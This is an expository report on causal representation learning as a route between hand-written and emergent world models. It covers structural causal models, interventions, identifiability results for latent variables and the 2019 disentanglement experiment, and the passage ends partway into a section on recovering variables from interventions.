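# Causal representation learning as a middle route between hand-written and emergent world models

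## What lies between a hand-written world model and one that emerges from training?

Causal representation learning (CRL) is a field of machine learning that tries to learn, from raw observations such as images, the variables that produced them and the causal relations among those variables. It combines two older lines of work. Statisticians, economists and philosophers developed mathematical models of cause and effect, which nearly always start from a list of variables that a person chose in advance. Deep learning needs no such list because it trains large neural networks directly on data such as pixels or text, but the trained network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers that are hard to interpret. CRL aims for the readable structure of causal models without the hand-made list.

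A world model is a representation that an AI system can use to predict what happens next and what its actions would change. *World Models* (2026), a survey, links the modern idea to model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how its environment responds to it as well as how to act. Such an agent can try out an action in simulation before taking it. People can write an explicit world model by hand, as engineers do when they program a physics simulator. An emergent world model can form inside a network trained to predict or act, with no variables specified in advance. Causal representation learning (CRL) is a possible route between the two.

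### The four parts of a world model

Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, object that the term "world model" now covers simulators, next-frame predictors, compressed summaries of a scene and whatever knowledge a large generative model holds. They separate three things that the term conflates. A predictor specifies what is likely to happen next. A representation turns raw observations into usable variables. A causal model specifies mechanisms, and therefore what would happen if somebody changed something.

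Their running example is a robot at a table with a red block, a blue block and a goal region. The robot receives camera images and can push the blocks. A complete world model for this robot needs variables, such as the position and speed of each block and of the gripper. It needs a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. For example, the gripper's position affects the red block's position, but a block's colour affects nothing else on the table. The model also needs mechanisms, the rules by which each variable depends on its direct causes, such as how far a push of a given force moves a block. Finally, it needs a map from observations to variables, which takes the camera image and returns the positions.

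That map has to undo the natural process that turns positions into pixels. The literature calls this process the mixing function, and calls the unrecorded quantities that generate the data latent variables. Kori and Russo's definition has matching parts and adds a utility function, which scores outcomes against the robot's goal. The four parts don't include a utility function because it describes what the agent wants.

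The routes to a world model differ in who supplies each part.

| Part | Written by people | Emergent from training | Learned by CRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | People name them | Nobody names them; the network may or may not form them | Learned from data, under assumptions that people choose |
| Causal graph | People draw it | Nobody draws it; any graph is implicit | Learned from data, under assumptions that people choose |
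| Mechanisms | People write the rules | Spread through the network's weights | Learned, with a separate rule for each variable |
| Map from observations to variables | People build it, or enter the variables directly | Inside the network, where researchers have to look for it | Learned together with the variables |

Chess is well suited to a hand-written world model. Its variables are the pieces and squares, its rules fit on a page, and a program can receive the board position directly instead of inferring it from an image. A kitchen is much harder to model by hand, because nobody has a complete list of the things in it that matter or the rules for how they interact.

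For the second column, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a test in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Under this test, a network contains a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, can read a simplified state of the world off the network's internal activity. To exclude trivial cases, they also require that no equally simple function can read the same state off the raw input or the output. Accurate prediction alone is not enough. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and they see no use in saying such a program has a model of the game. Their definition is narrower than the one used here because it covers the state of the world but leaves the effects of actions for later work. How often ordinary training produces such models is an experimental question with its own literature.

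The third column is easiest to see in the version that Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, set out for statisticians. Each observation $x$, say an image, comes from a short list of latent variables $z$:

$$x = f(z) + \varepsilon, \qquad z = Az + \nu$$

Here $f$ is the mixing function, $\varepsilon$ and $\nu$ are noise, and $A$ is a square table of numbers. A non-zero entry in $A$ means that one latent variable directly affects another, so the table holds both the graph and, in this linear case, the mechanisms. Much of the field does not assume linearity. The learner sees only $x$. It does not know $f$, $A$ or $z$, and may not know how many latent variables there are. Psychologists who used related models for test scores usually specified the causal relations among the latent variables in advance. Moran and Aragam credit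 Silva and colleagues' 2006 work with first stating the problem with both the variables and their relations unknown.

The variables have to be latent because the recorded quantities are often the wrong causal variables. Changing a single pixel doesn't correspond to anything a person does to a scene, and the background occupies different pixels from one photograph to the next. Genetics is a less extreme case. Experimenters can alter a single gene's activity, but genes often act in coordinated groups, and Moran and Aragam suggest that treating each group as one causal variable may be more efficient.

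Real systems combine features from different columns. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) adds a module to existing world-model systems that learns a graph over their latent factors, which puts it on the CRL route. In *CausalWM* (2026), a video-prediction model for robots, people chose the intermediate variables and their order. The model first predicts how each pixel moves and where each point lies in three dimensions, and only then the future images. The network learns these steps, but the paper disclaims any attempt to find unknown causal factors in the data.

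### Seeing and intervening

The usual mathematical form for the graph and the mechanisms is the structural causal model. The tradition behind it goes back to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. Each variable $X_i$ gets its value from an assignment

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for its direct causes (its "parents" in the graph), $U_i$ for a noise term that covers everything unexplained, and $f_i$ for the function that combines them. The noise terms are independent of one another. The sign $:=$ marks a direction: the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, and algebra does not license turning the statement round.

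The smallest interesting case has two variables. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, use the altitude $A$ and average annual temperature $T$ of weather stations. With round figures chosen for illustration, altitude in kilometres and temperature in degrees Celsius, the model could be

$$A := U_A, \qquad T := 15 - 6.5\,A + U_T$$

Suppose that the stations of one country have a mean altitude of 1 km with a standard deviation of 0.5 km, that the temperature noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and that both are normally distributed. Somebody who learns only that a station averages 2 degrees should guess that it stands at about 1.9 km, since cold stations tend to be high ones. Now suppose instead that an engineer encloses a randomly chosen station and cools it to 2 degrees. The station has not moved, and the best guess for its altitude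 is still 1 km. Causal notation keeps the two cases apart by writing $do(\cdot)$ for a value set from outside:

$$E[A \mid T = 2] \approx 1.9, \qquad E[A \mid do(T = 2)] = 1$$

In this model, observing a station's altitude and setting it give the same expected temperature, because nothing else influences both variables. The expected temperature is 2 degrees whether a station is already at 2 km or is moved there.

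The model can also be used to work out what would have happened under different conditions. Suppose a station at 1 km averaged 9 degrees. The formula gives 8.5, so this station's noise term was +0.5. With the same noise term, the station would have averaged 2.5 degrees at 2 km. This calculation needs the noise of that particular station, which is why Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish a full structural model from a causal graph with probabilities attached. Such a graph can predict the average effects of interventions, but not what would have happened to a single station.

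A purely statistical model, which records only how often each altitude occurs with each temperature, doesn't show what causes what. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that, across European countries, the number of storks predicts the human birth rate reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both. Without further assumptions, all three explanations can produce exactly the same data, so we can't tell which is right from observations alone, however many we collect. Theorists call a model identifiable when unlimited data would be enough to single it out, up to stated harmless differences.

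### Kinds of intervention

An intervention in this framework changes one or more of the assignments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* stresses that any suitably external causal process can be an intervention, even without human action, such as a storm that knocks out a sensor.

A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its causes and sets its value or its distribution from outside. Cooling the station enclosure to exactly 2 degrees replaces the whole temperature assignment with $T := 2$. Moran and Aragam work through a case with four latent variables in which the first affects the third both directly and by way of the second. Somebody then fixes the second variable at a value $z_2^*$. The equations become

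$$z_1 = \nu_1, \quad z_2 = z_2^*, \quad z_3 = -3z_1 + 3z_2^* + \nu_3, \quad z_4 = z_3 + \nu_4$$

Only the line for $z_2$ has changed. The variable $z_1$ still affects $z_3$ directly but no longer through $z_2$, and the fixed value of $z_2$ affects $z_4$ through $z_3$.

A soft intervention changes a variable's mechanism but may leave the variable dependent on its causes. If a region's climate grew more humid and its air cooled by 5 degrees per kilometre of altitude instead of 6.5, temperature would still depend on altitude, but by a different rule. Many changes in practice are closer to this than to fixing a variable's value from outside. For example, when a drug partly suppresses a gene, the cell's own controls still act on the gene's remaining activity.

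The learner may also not know which variable an intervention acted on. Such "uncertain" interventions, which Schölkopf and colleagues list as a separate category, complicate ordinary causal analysis. In CRL they are close to the norm because the variables are hidden. For example, an experimenter may know which drug went into the dish without knowing which latent variable it acted on.

The concept of intervention also covers unintended changes. An environment is a dataset gathered under one fixed set of conditions, such as the images from one hospital or the data from one country's stations. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it meets later. Schölkopf and colleagues treat every such shift as a change in at least one mechanism, so they can describe a new hospital, a new camera and a deliberate experiment in the same terms.

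### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

The weather model can also be applied to a second, flatter country, where stations have a mean altitude of 0.5 km and a standard deviation of 0.2 km. The physics of air is the same, so a station at 1 km still averages 8.5 degrees. But the best guess of altitude from temperature changes, and a station that averages 2 degrees is now probably at about 1.4 km, rather than 1.9 km as in the first country. A system that had learned to predict altitude from temperature in the first country would therefore go wrong in the second, but one that had learned to predict temperature from altitude would not.

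The example illustrates the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which Schölkopf and colleagues state for systems in general. Under this principle, the process that generates the data consists of separate modules, one per variable, that neither influence nor inform one another. Changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were, so moving the stations does not alter how air cools with height. Knowing one mechanism also gives no information about another, so a complete survey of station altitudes would not help anyone guess the cooling rate. The mechanisms are independent even though the values of altitude and temperature are strongly correlated.

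Invariance under intervention has long been central to this way of modelling, and *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of three frameworks for causal reasoning, says that structural models emphasise it. But it is an assumption about the world that can fail. Schölkopf and colleagues mention optical illusions that work only from one exact viewpoint. The brain assumes that an object's shape doesn't depend on where the viewer stands, which is nearly always true, and the illusion relies on a case where it is false.

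From the principle they draw the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis: small changes in the distribution of data usually come from a change in a few mechanisms, not in all of them at once. The two countries show what this means in symbols. The joint distribution of altitude and temperature splits in two ways:

$$P(A,T) = P(A)\,P(T \mid A) = P(T)\,P(A \mid T)$$

Between the countries, only $P(A)$ changes in the causal split on the left, while both factors change in the split on the right. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a robot finger that moves and makes a cube fall. This changes two variables in a description that uses the positions of the finger and cube, but a great many in one that uses pixels.

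A CRL learner is not told the right variables, but if changes between environments look sparse in the right variables and spread out in the wrong ones, it can search for variables in which they look sparse. The hypothesis that changes are sparse describes only a tendency, as its original wording ("tend to", "usually") indicates. Several mechanisms can change at the same time without influencing one another, so independence alone does not guarantee sparse changes.

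### Two statements of the middle route

Schölkopf and colleagues rank models by what they can do. Physical models, typically sets of differential equations, rank highest. They predict under fixed conditions and under interventions, answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and give insight into the system. Statistical models rank lowest. They predict only while conditions stay fixed, but a machine can learn them from data. Causal models lie in between. They can still predict under intervention but leave out most of the physical detail.

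The ranking also has a column for whether a model can be learned from data. Statistical models get a yes. Physical models get a question mark because, in the paper's account, it usually takes an intelligent human to come up with a differential equation. Causal models also get a question mark, and learning them from data is the research problem. If a machine could do it, causal models would combine most of the benefit of physical models with the ease of building statistical ones.

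Their scale runs from physics to statistics, which is not quite the same as running from hand-written to emergent. A hand-written model can be crude and unphysical, and a network trained purely on prediction might contain more causal structure than its training objective required. Kori and Russo (August 2026) frame the choice directly in terms of world models and want to avoid "two unhelpful extremes". One treats the world model as a black box with no explicit variables or mechanisms, and the other assumes that somebody has already specified the right ones.

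Recent systems can be placed at different points between hand-written and emergent world models. Dreamer is an agent that learns a compact internal state from its sensory input and practises within its own predictions. It handles many control tasks, but its internal state need not have any causal meaning. Other methods learn a structure of sparse dependencies among state variables, but rely on people to supply those variables.

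Kori and Russo's remedy is to ask separately which variables the data can determine and up to what differences, which arrows it can determine, and when a prediction about an action describes the action's effect. For the last question, they borrow conditions from medical statistics. Suppose the robot learns from recordings of a human operator who pushed only blocks she could see were light, and the model doesn't include weight. The model will learn that pushing moves blocks, which is true in the recordings but misleading for a robot that pushes every block. Kori and Russo therefore count a prediction as causal only if the actions in the data were random, or if the model's state includes every common cause of the action and its outcome. The data must also contain each action in each kind of situation, and the recorded outcome of an action must match the outcome that setting the action from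 outside would produce. Where these conditions fail, interventions or expert knowledge are needed.

Neither paper shows that the middle route works. The 2021 paper, which Moran and Aragam call a position paper, reviews earlier results, calls CRL an open problem and sets out a research agenda that includes finding compelling evidence that causal models beat non-causal ones on real tasks. Among the obstacles, it notes that researchers did not agree on which aspects of data reveal causal relations, and often lacked algorithms that scale even for the cases they understood. Five years later, Kori and Russo still leave a rigorous formalisation, practical algorithms and empirical tests of their own framework to future work.

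### What "reliable" means

Proponents of the middle route hope that a system with a causal model would be more reliable. To make that claim testable, this report defines a system as reliable to the extent that it correctly predicts the effects of actions, its predictions stay correct when conditions change, and it or its operators know under what conditions those predictions fail.

High accuracy on held-out test data establishes none of these, because test data normally come from the same conditions as the training data. Schölkopf and colleagues cite a system for detecting diabetic eye disease whose accuracy suffered in clinics in Thailand, where socio-economic factors affected how it performed. They argue that people who rely on an algorithm for decisions need to trust that its predictions remain valid when circumstances change, and they give this a mathematical form. Let $\mathbb{P}$ be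 the set of distributions that some stated collection of interventions could produce. The error that matters for a predictor $g$ of an outcome $Y$ from inputs $X$ is then the worst one in the set:

$$R(g) = \max_{P^\dagger \in \mathbb{P}} \; E_{P^\dagger}\big[\mathrm{loss}(Y, g(X))\big]$$

The formula covers changed conditions, but someone has to specify which interventions belong in $\mathbb{P}$. If the training environments do not cover that set, the extra error can be arbitrarily large.

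Users of a model need to know where it stops working. The weather formula above works well for stations on mountains, but at 30 km it gives −180°C, although the air there is roughly −47°C. It fails because temperature stops falling steadily at around 11 km, and the formula does not include that limit. Li and colleagues expect general-purpose networks to have similar limits, and speculate that researchers will find at most "local" world models in them, which hold for part of the world. For causal models, Schölkopf and colleagues recommend stating the permitted interventions along with the equations. They also suggest that learning when causal variables can be recovered from data could show which interventions a predictor is robust to.

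## Can causal variables be recovered by observation alone?

Suppose a learner has a single dataset from a single environment, such as a large set of unlabelled, unordered photographs of a kitchen in which nobody has intervened. With enough photographs and a large enough network, the learner can match the distribution of the data very closely. Even then, whether it has found the variables behind the photographs depends on identifiability.

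Let $M$ stand for a candidate model, meaning a set of latent variables, the causal graph and mechanisms that relate them, and a mixing function. Let $P_M(X)$ be the distribution of observations that $M$ produces. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a family of models as identifiable if no two different members produce the same distribution. For latent variables this is too strict. No photograph could reveal whether the cup's position should come before the kettle's in a list, or whether it should be in centimetres or inches. Researchers therefore choose an equivalence relation $\sim$, which sets out the harmless differences, and ask only that models with the same distribution be equivalent:

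$$P_M(X) = P_{M'}(X) \;\Longrightarrow\; M \sim M'$$

The usefulness of such a result depends on which differences $\sim$ allows. If the variables are recovered up to order and scale, each learned variable matches one true variable. When the mixing is nonlinear, "scale" has to include any invertible change of units, such as from watts to decibels. Recovery up to rotation is weaker because each learned variable may blend several true ones, so a single number may not be enough to give the cup's position. For causal models, *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) also requires the learned graph to match the true one, apart from the order of the variables.

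A good fit shows only that a model is one of those that could have produced the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is positive. The share of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, as does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. Even unlimited flips would reveal only the exact share of heads, not $\mu$. A better training algorithm wouldn't help, because identifiability is a property of the family of models, not of the method that fits them.

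### Three models of the same data

The same problem arises in a very small causal model. Let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be independent noise terms, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and let

$$Z_1 := U_1, \qquad Z_2 := Z_1 + U_2$$

The learner never sees $Z_1$ or $Z_2$. Two instruments give readings that blend them, in proportions the learner doesn't know:

$$X_1 = Z_1 + Z_2, \qquad X_2 = 2Z_2 - Z_1$$

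Substitution gives $X_1 = 2U_1 + U_2$ and $X_2 = U_1 + 2U_2$. Both readings therefore have mean 0 and variance 5, and their covariance is 4. Means, variances and covariances determine a normal distribution, so we could learn nothing more from unlimited data.

Call this true model the linked model, since it has an arrow from $Z_1$ to $Z_2$. An unlinked model takes $U_1$ and $U_2$ themselves as the latent variables, with no arrow between them, and uses the blend $X_1 = 2U_1 + U_2$, $X_2 = U_1 + 2U_2$. It produces exactly the same readings. A rotated model turns the pair $(U_1, U_2)$ through 45 degrees:

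$$W_1 = \frac{U_1 + U_2}{\sqrt2}, \quad W_2 = \frac{U_2 - U_1}{\sqrt2}, \qquad X_1 = \frac{3W_1 - W_2}{\sqrt2}, \quad X_2 = \frac{3W_1 + W_2}{\sqrt2}$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are again independent standard normal variables, and the readings again have variance $(9+1)/2 = 5$ and covariance $(9-1)/2 = 4$. The same holds for any other angle. The models' predictions differ only when someone intervenes to set a latent variable.

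| Model | Set its first variable to 1 | Set its second variable to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked ($Z_1 \to Z_2$) | $X_1 = 2 + U_2$, $\;X_2 = 1 + 2U_2$ | $X_1 = 1 + U_1$, $\;X_2 = 2 - U_1$ |
| Unlinked ($U_1$, $U_2$) | $X_1 = 2 + U_2$, $\;X_2 = 1 + 2U_2$ | $X_1 = 1 + 2U_1$, $\;X_2 = 2 + U_1$ |
| Rotated ($W_1$, $W_2$) | $X_1 = 2.12 - 0.71W_2$, $\;X_2 = 2.12 + 0.71W_2$ | $X_1 = -0.71 + 2.12W_1$, $\;X_2 = 0.71 + 2.12W_1$ |

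The linked and unlinked models have the same first variable, $Z_1 = U_1$, but different second variables. If an intervention fixes the second variable, only the first still varies, which moves the two readings in opposite directions in the linked model and in the same direction in the unlinked model. Reordering the variables or changing their units doesn't remove this difference. All three models predict undisturbed readings equally well, so more data from the same conditions couldn't distinguish them, but data from an intervention could.

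Statisticians have known about the rotation problem for decades from factor analysis, the classical method for explaining many measurements by a few hidden factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues give an informal reason for it. With $n$ latent variables and as many readings, the mixing matrix has $n^2$ unknown entries, but the data have only about $n^2/2$ distinct variances and covariances. The example has three known numbers and four unknowns.

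### Non-normal noise and the direction of the arrows

Two independent standard normal variables, plotted together, form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, whereas two uniform variables form a square, which looks different after most rotations. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference to recover independent sources from linear mixtures, such as separate voices from several microphones in one room. Since a mixture of independent variables is usually closer to a normal distribution than the variables themselves, ICA can search for the combinations of observed signals furthest from normal. When the mixing is linear, it recovers the sources up to order and scale, provided at most one is normal, as Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*.

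If the noise in the example were uniform, this would eliminate the rotated model. The unlinked model would survive, because the independent sources are $U_1$ and $U_2$, while the causal variables are $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. In matrix form,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

ICA finds the matrix on the left, up to order and scale. The true model is the product on the right, where the first matrix is the mixing function and the second holds the causal link. Infinitely many other pairs of matrices have the same product, including a pair with no causal link. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this last pair the "spurious ICA solution". It exists for every structural causal model without loops, because the equations can be substituted into one another until every variable depends only on noise terms. A learner that knows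 nothing about the mixing function can therefore always absorb the causal links into it.

As with the storks and the birth rate, the arrows are uncertain even when the variables aren't hidden. Suppose that somebody could record $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ directly, with normal noise as before. The reversed model

$$Z_2 := V_2, \qquad Z_1 := 0.5\,Z_2 + V_1$$

with noise variances of 2 for $V_2$ and 0.5 for $V_1$, gives exactly the same joint distribution, and in this model setting $Z_1$ has no effect on $Z_2$. In general, observations of recorded variables determine the causal graph only up to Markov equivalence, which means that graphs implying the same pattern of independences are indistinguishable. For example, with three variables, the chain $A \to B \to C$, its reverse, and a graph in which $B$ causes both $A$ and $C$ all imply that $A$ and $C$ are unrelated once $B$ is known. A graph in which $A$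 and $C$ both cause $B$ implies a different pattern, so observation can pick it out. Further assumptions about the mechanisms can settle more of the arrows. If the noise is not normal and the effects are linear, for instance, then the direction between two recorded variables is identifiable.

CRL has to resolve both ambiguities at once. Nonlinear mixing makes this harder, because the learner then cannot recover even the independent noise terms.

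### Unrestricted mixing functions

A camera mixes positions and colours into pixels nonlinearly. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved that nonlinear ICA always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted.

The construction behind this goes back to the statistician Georges Darmois in the early 1950s, and children's growth charts use the same trick. Suppose that the data are the heights and weights of children, which are strongly related. Replace each child's weight by its percentile among children of the same height:

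$$z = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$$

A child's weight percentile among children of the same height is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it's independent of height. Height and this percentile are two independent "sources", and an invertible function turns them back into the original heights and weights exactly. Starting from weight instead would give a different pair of sources. Neither pair need have anything to do with the diet and genes that produced the measurements.

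The construction extends to any number of variables. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019), a paper on combining several views of the same sources, describes it as a generalisation of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes a set of vectors perpendicular one at a time. Given some independent uniform variables, the next one is the percentile of a further observation among cases where the earlier variables take the same values. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that the data can first be transformed in any way, so any feature of the data could count as an independent source, including the brightness of one background pixel in the kitchen photographs. Assuming non-normal sources no longer helps, because a further change of units gives each false source whatever distribution the theory requires.

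Twenty years later, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a related result for machine learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Researchers were then training networks on unlabelled images, hoping to learn disentangled representations, in which changing one true factor changes one learned variable. Theorem 1 of the paper states that, for any two or more independent latent variables $z$ with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, yet almost everywhere every component of $f(z)$ depends on every component of $z$.

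The proof builds such a function in four steps:

1. Replace each variable by its percentile, which makes all of them uniform.
2. Convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard normal variable.
3. Rotate the result, using a rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, which restores the original distributions.

If two latent variables are at percentiles 0.9 and 0.5, their normal values are 1.28 and 0. The 45-degree rotation used above turns these into 0.91 and −0.91, which are percentiles 0.82 and 0.18. If only the first true variable then drops to percentile 0.5, both normal values are 0 before and after the rotation, so both new variables move to percentile 0.5. Changing one true variable has therefore changed both new ones. Step 3 preserves the joint distribution because independent standard normal variables have the same joint distribution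 after a rotation. Steps 1 and 2 let the argument use that symmetry for variables that are not normal.

The new variables can replace the old ones in any model of images. The rival model's mixing function first undoes $f$ and then draws the picture as before, so the images have the same distribution. If a method finds a representation that perfectly separates the cup's position from its colour, that same representation is completely entangled relative to the rival's variables. The method cannot tell from the images alone which model produced them. Locatello and colleagues describe the result as perhaps unsurprising, given the earlier work on ICA, and claim novelty mainly for explicitly constructing the fully entangled variables.

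Theorem 1 covers only independent latent variables, whereas causal variables usually depend on one another. Assuming dependence does not make them recoverable. Gresele and colleagues note that Darmois's method yields independent components even when the true sources are dependent, so no fixed distribution over the latent variables is enough to identify them if the mixing function is unrestricted. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) proposes an identifiable alternative and attributes the failure of earlier deep latent-variable models to the same cause, a latent distribution that is not conditioned on any additional observed variables.

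### The 2019 experiment

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods worked anyway. They compared six variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers (ten in this study) and learns to rebuild the image from them. Each variant adds a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. The team trained each variant at six penalty strengths on seven datasets of simple images, such as shapes, cars and toys, whose true factors are known. They repeated each combination with 50 random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training such as the network's starting weights, for a total of 12,600 models. Because disentanglement had no agreed definition, they scored every model on six measures. Five of these broadly agreed with one another, though less closely on some datasets than on others.

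The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, with the rest attributed to the random seed. Runs with poor settings often outscored runs with good ones because of a luckier seed.

They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. For example, how well a model rebuilt its images was not a useful guide to its disentanglement. Good settings did not transfer well between datasets either. They chose the best-scoring setting for one seed and compared it with a randomly chosen model on another seed. The chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and the measure stayed the same. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure changed too, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

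Finally, the study tested advocates' claim that a system would need fewer labelled examples to learn a new task from a disentangled representation. It trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation, and divided their accuracy after 100 examples by their accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably do better on this ratio. The paper advises caution, since few of the models were well disentangled to begin with, and a study of models trained with labels might give different results. These were also small networks trained on toy images, and their scores reflect what methods could do in 2019, though the theorem applies to networks of any size.

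### Assumptions that restore identifiability

Theorem 1 concerns arbitrary generative models. A rival model prevents identifiability only if it belongs to the family under consideration, so an assumption that excludes the rivals restores identifiability. Such an assumption can restrict the latent variables, the mixing function or both.

In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) assume both that the latent variables fall into clusters, each with a normal distribution, and that the mixing function is piecewise affine, meaning that it is made of straight-line pieces joined together. Many neural networks compute functions of this kind. The learner does not need to know which cluster an observation belongs to or how many clusters there are. If the mixing function also does not fold too much of the latent space onto itself,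 the distribution of the latent variables is identifiable up to an affine transformation, which can blend, stretch and shift the variables.

The latent variables can be recovered up to order, scale and shift under two more conditions. They must be independent within each cluster, and there must be two clusters between which each variable's variance changes by a different factor. For example, two variables might both have variance 1 in one cluster and have variances 4 and 1 in another. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees keeps their covariance at 0 in the first cluster but makes it −1.5 in the second. The rotated variables are not independent in the second cluster, so the family excludes them.

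Neither result is fully adequate for causal purposes. The stronger one does not cover the linked model above, where $Z_1$ affects $Z_2$ directly, because it requires independence within clusters. The weaker one allows such links but may recover only blends of the variables. With a single normal cluster, as in that example, Kivva and colleagues recover the mixing function only up to rotation. They also show that identifiability fails if either main assumption is dropped. A mixing function that folds the space can also prevent recovery. With $|z|$, for example, narrow clusters centred at −2, −1 and 3 produce the same data as clusters centred at −2, 1 and 3.

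In one experiment, researchers trained a model of this type ten times on images of handwritten digits and compared the learned variables between runs. The correlations were 0.91 to 0.94 on a lenient score and about 0.7 on a strict one. This is evidence that training is stable, but the true latent variables behind handwriting are unknown, so the experiment could not show whether the runs had recovered them.

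Independent mechanism analysis, which Gresele and colleagues propose, keeps independent sources and restricts the mixing function. Its motivation is the principle of independent causal mechanisms. At a party, nobody arranges where each guest stands to suit the positions of the other guests and the microphones, so each voice should affect the recordings in its own unrelated way. Mathematically, the directions in which small changes to each source move the observations should be at right angles:

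$$\log|\det J_f(s)| = \sum_i \log\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i}(s)\right\|$$

Here $J_f$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the mixing function $f$, and its columns are the directions in question. Also requiring every direction to have length 1 would be useless, because only linear functions satisfy that condition.

Gresele and colleagues prove that their condition excludes Darmois's false solutions whenever at least two observed variables depend on each other. The condition also excludes most rotations of the kind used in Theorem 1, but only if the mixing function preserves angles and at least one source is not normally distributed. In simulations with 1,000 random mixing functions, all the Darmois solutions clearly violated the condition. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) reports that nobody has yet shown that the condition alone gives full identifiability.

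An assumption of this sort also has to be true of the system. In the two-variable example, the unlinked model's directions are $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, and the rotated model's are proportional to $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Only the rotated model's directions are at right angles. A learner that assumed right angles would therefore choose the rotated model, which is wrong because the true mix does not satisfy that assumption.

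Sparsity is another possible restriction on the mixing function. If each source affects only some of the observed variables, blending two sources usually creates additional influences, so the true sources are the ones with the fewest. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that a suitable sparse structure is enough to recover independent sources up to order and a separate change of units for each. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) cites a result that is more useful for causal variables because it relies on sparsity without requiring the sources to be independent. The same paper lists other restrictions that researchers have tried, such as requiring the mixing function to be close to linear, to preserve angles or to add up separate contributions, and says that these lack a comprehensive identifiability theory.

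Work published in October 2026 continues along these lines. *DSReg* (2026) concerns models that learn latent variables without reconstructing the observations. An earlier proof for such models recovered normally distributed latent variables only up to rotation. *DSReg* recovers each variable up to order and sign, assuming that the pattern of influences is sufficiently diverse and that influences do not cancel out. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a review, describes a result that also recovers the graph, provided the latent variables form a hierarchy and the model meets several further conditions. Each variable is then identifiable up to a change of units. Most other CRL results in the review depend on more than a single set of observations, such as paired data, time sequences or several environments.

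A close fit to the data is poor evidence that such assumptions hold. Kivva and colleagues point out that their family of models can approximate any distribution of data, and they count it as an advantage that the restrictions don't make the models less flexible. But this also means that a model from the family will fit well whether or not the real latent variables form clusters. Kivva and colleagues also caution that the piecewise affine assumption may not hold for real-world problems. Support for an assumption therefore has to come from knowledge of how the data arose, such as an engineer's knowledge that each sensor on a machine responds only to the parts nearest to it.

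## What do interventions make recoverable?

Experimenters usually know which measurements they took under normal conditions and which they took after changing something. The simplest theorems assume that an experiment changes the mechanism of one latent variable and leaves the mixing function and the other mechanisms alone. Learning does not require knowing which variable's mechanism changed, or having matched pairs that show the same scene before and after the change.

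### Recovering two hidden variables

In the linked model, $Z_1 := U_1$ and $Z_2 := Z_1 + U_2$, and the two instruments read $X_1 = Z_1 + Z_2$ and $X_2 = 2Z_2 - Z_1$. Under normal conditions (environment 0) the unlinked and rotated models fit these readings equally well. Suppose that an experimenter adds two environments:

- In environment 1, she gives $Z_1$ a variance of 4 instead of 1. The mechanism of $Z_2$ stays the same.
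- In environment 2, she returns $Z_1$ to normal, cuts $Z_2$ off from $Z_1$ and gives $Z_2$ a variance of 1.

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, recover the hidden variables in such cases by comparing the inverses of the covariance matrices. Inverse covariances are useful here because they split up by mechanism. For normal variables, the logarithm of the probability density is a constant minus half of a sum of squares, with one square for each mechanism:

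$$\text{env. 0: } z_1^2 + (z_2 - z_1)^2, \qquad \text{env. 1: } \tfrac14 z_1^2 + (z_2-z_1)^2, \qquad \text{env. 2: } z_1^2 + z_2^2$$

The coefficients in these expressions are the entries of the inverse covariance matrices of $Z$:

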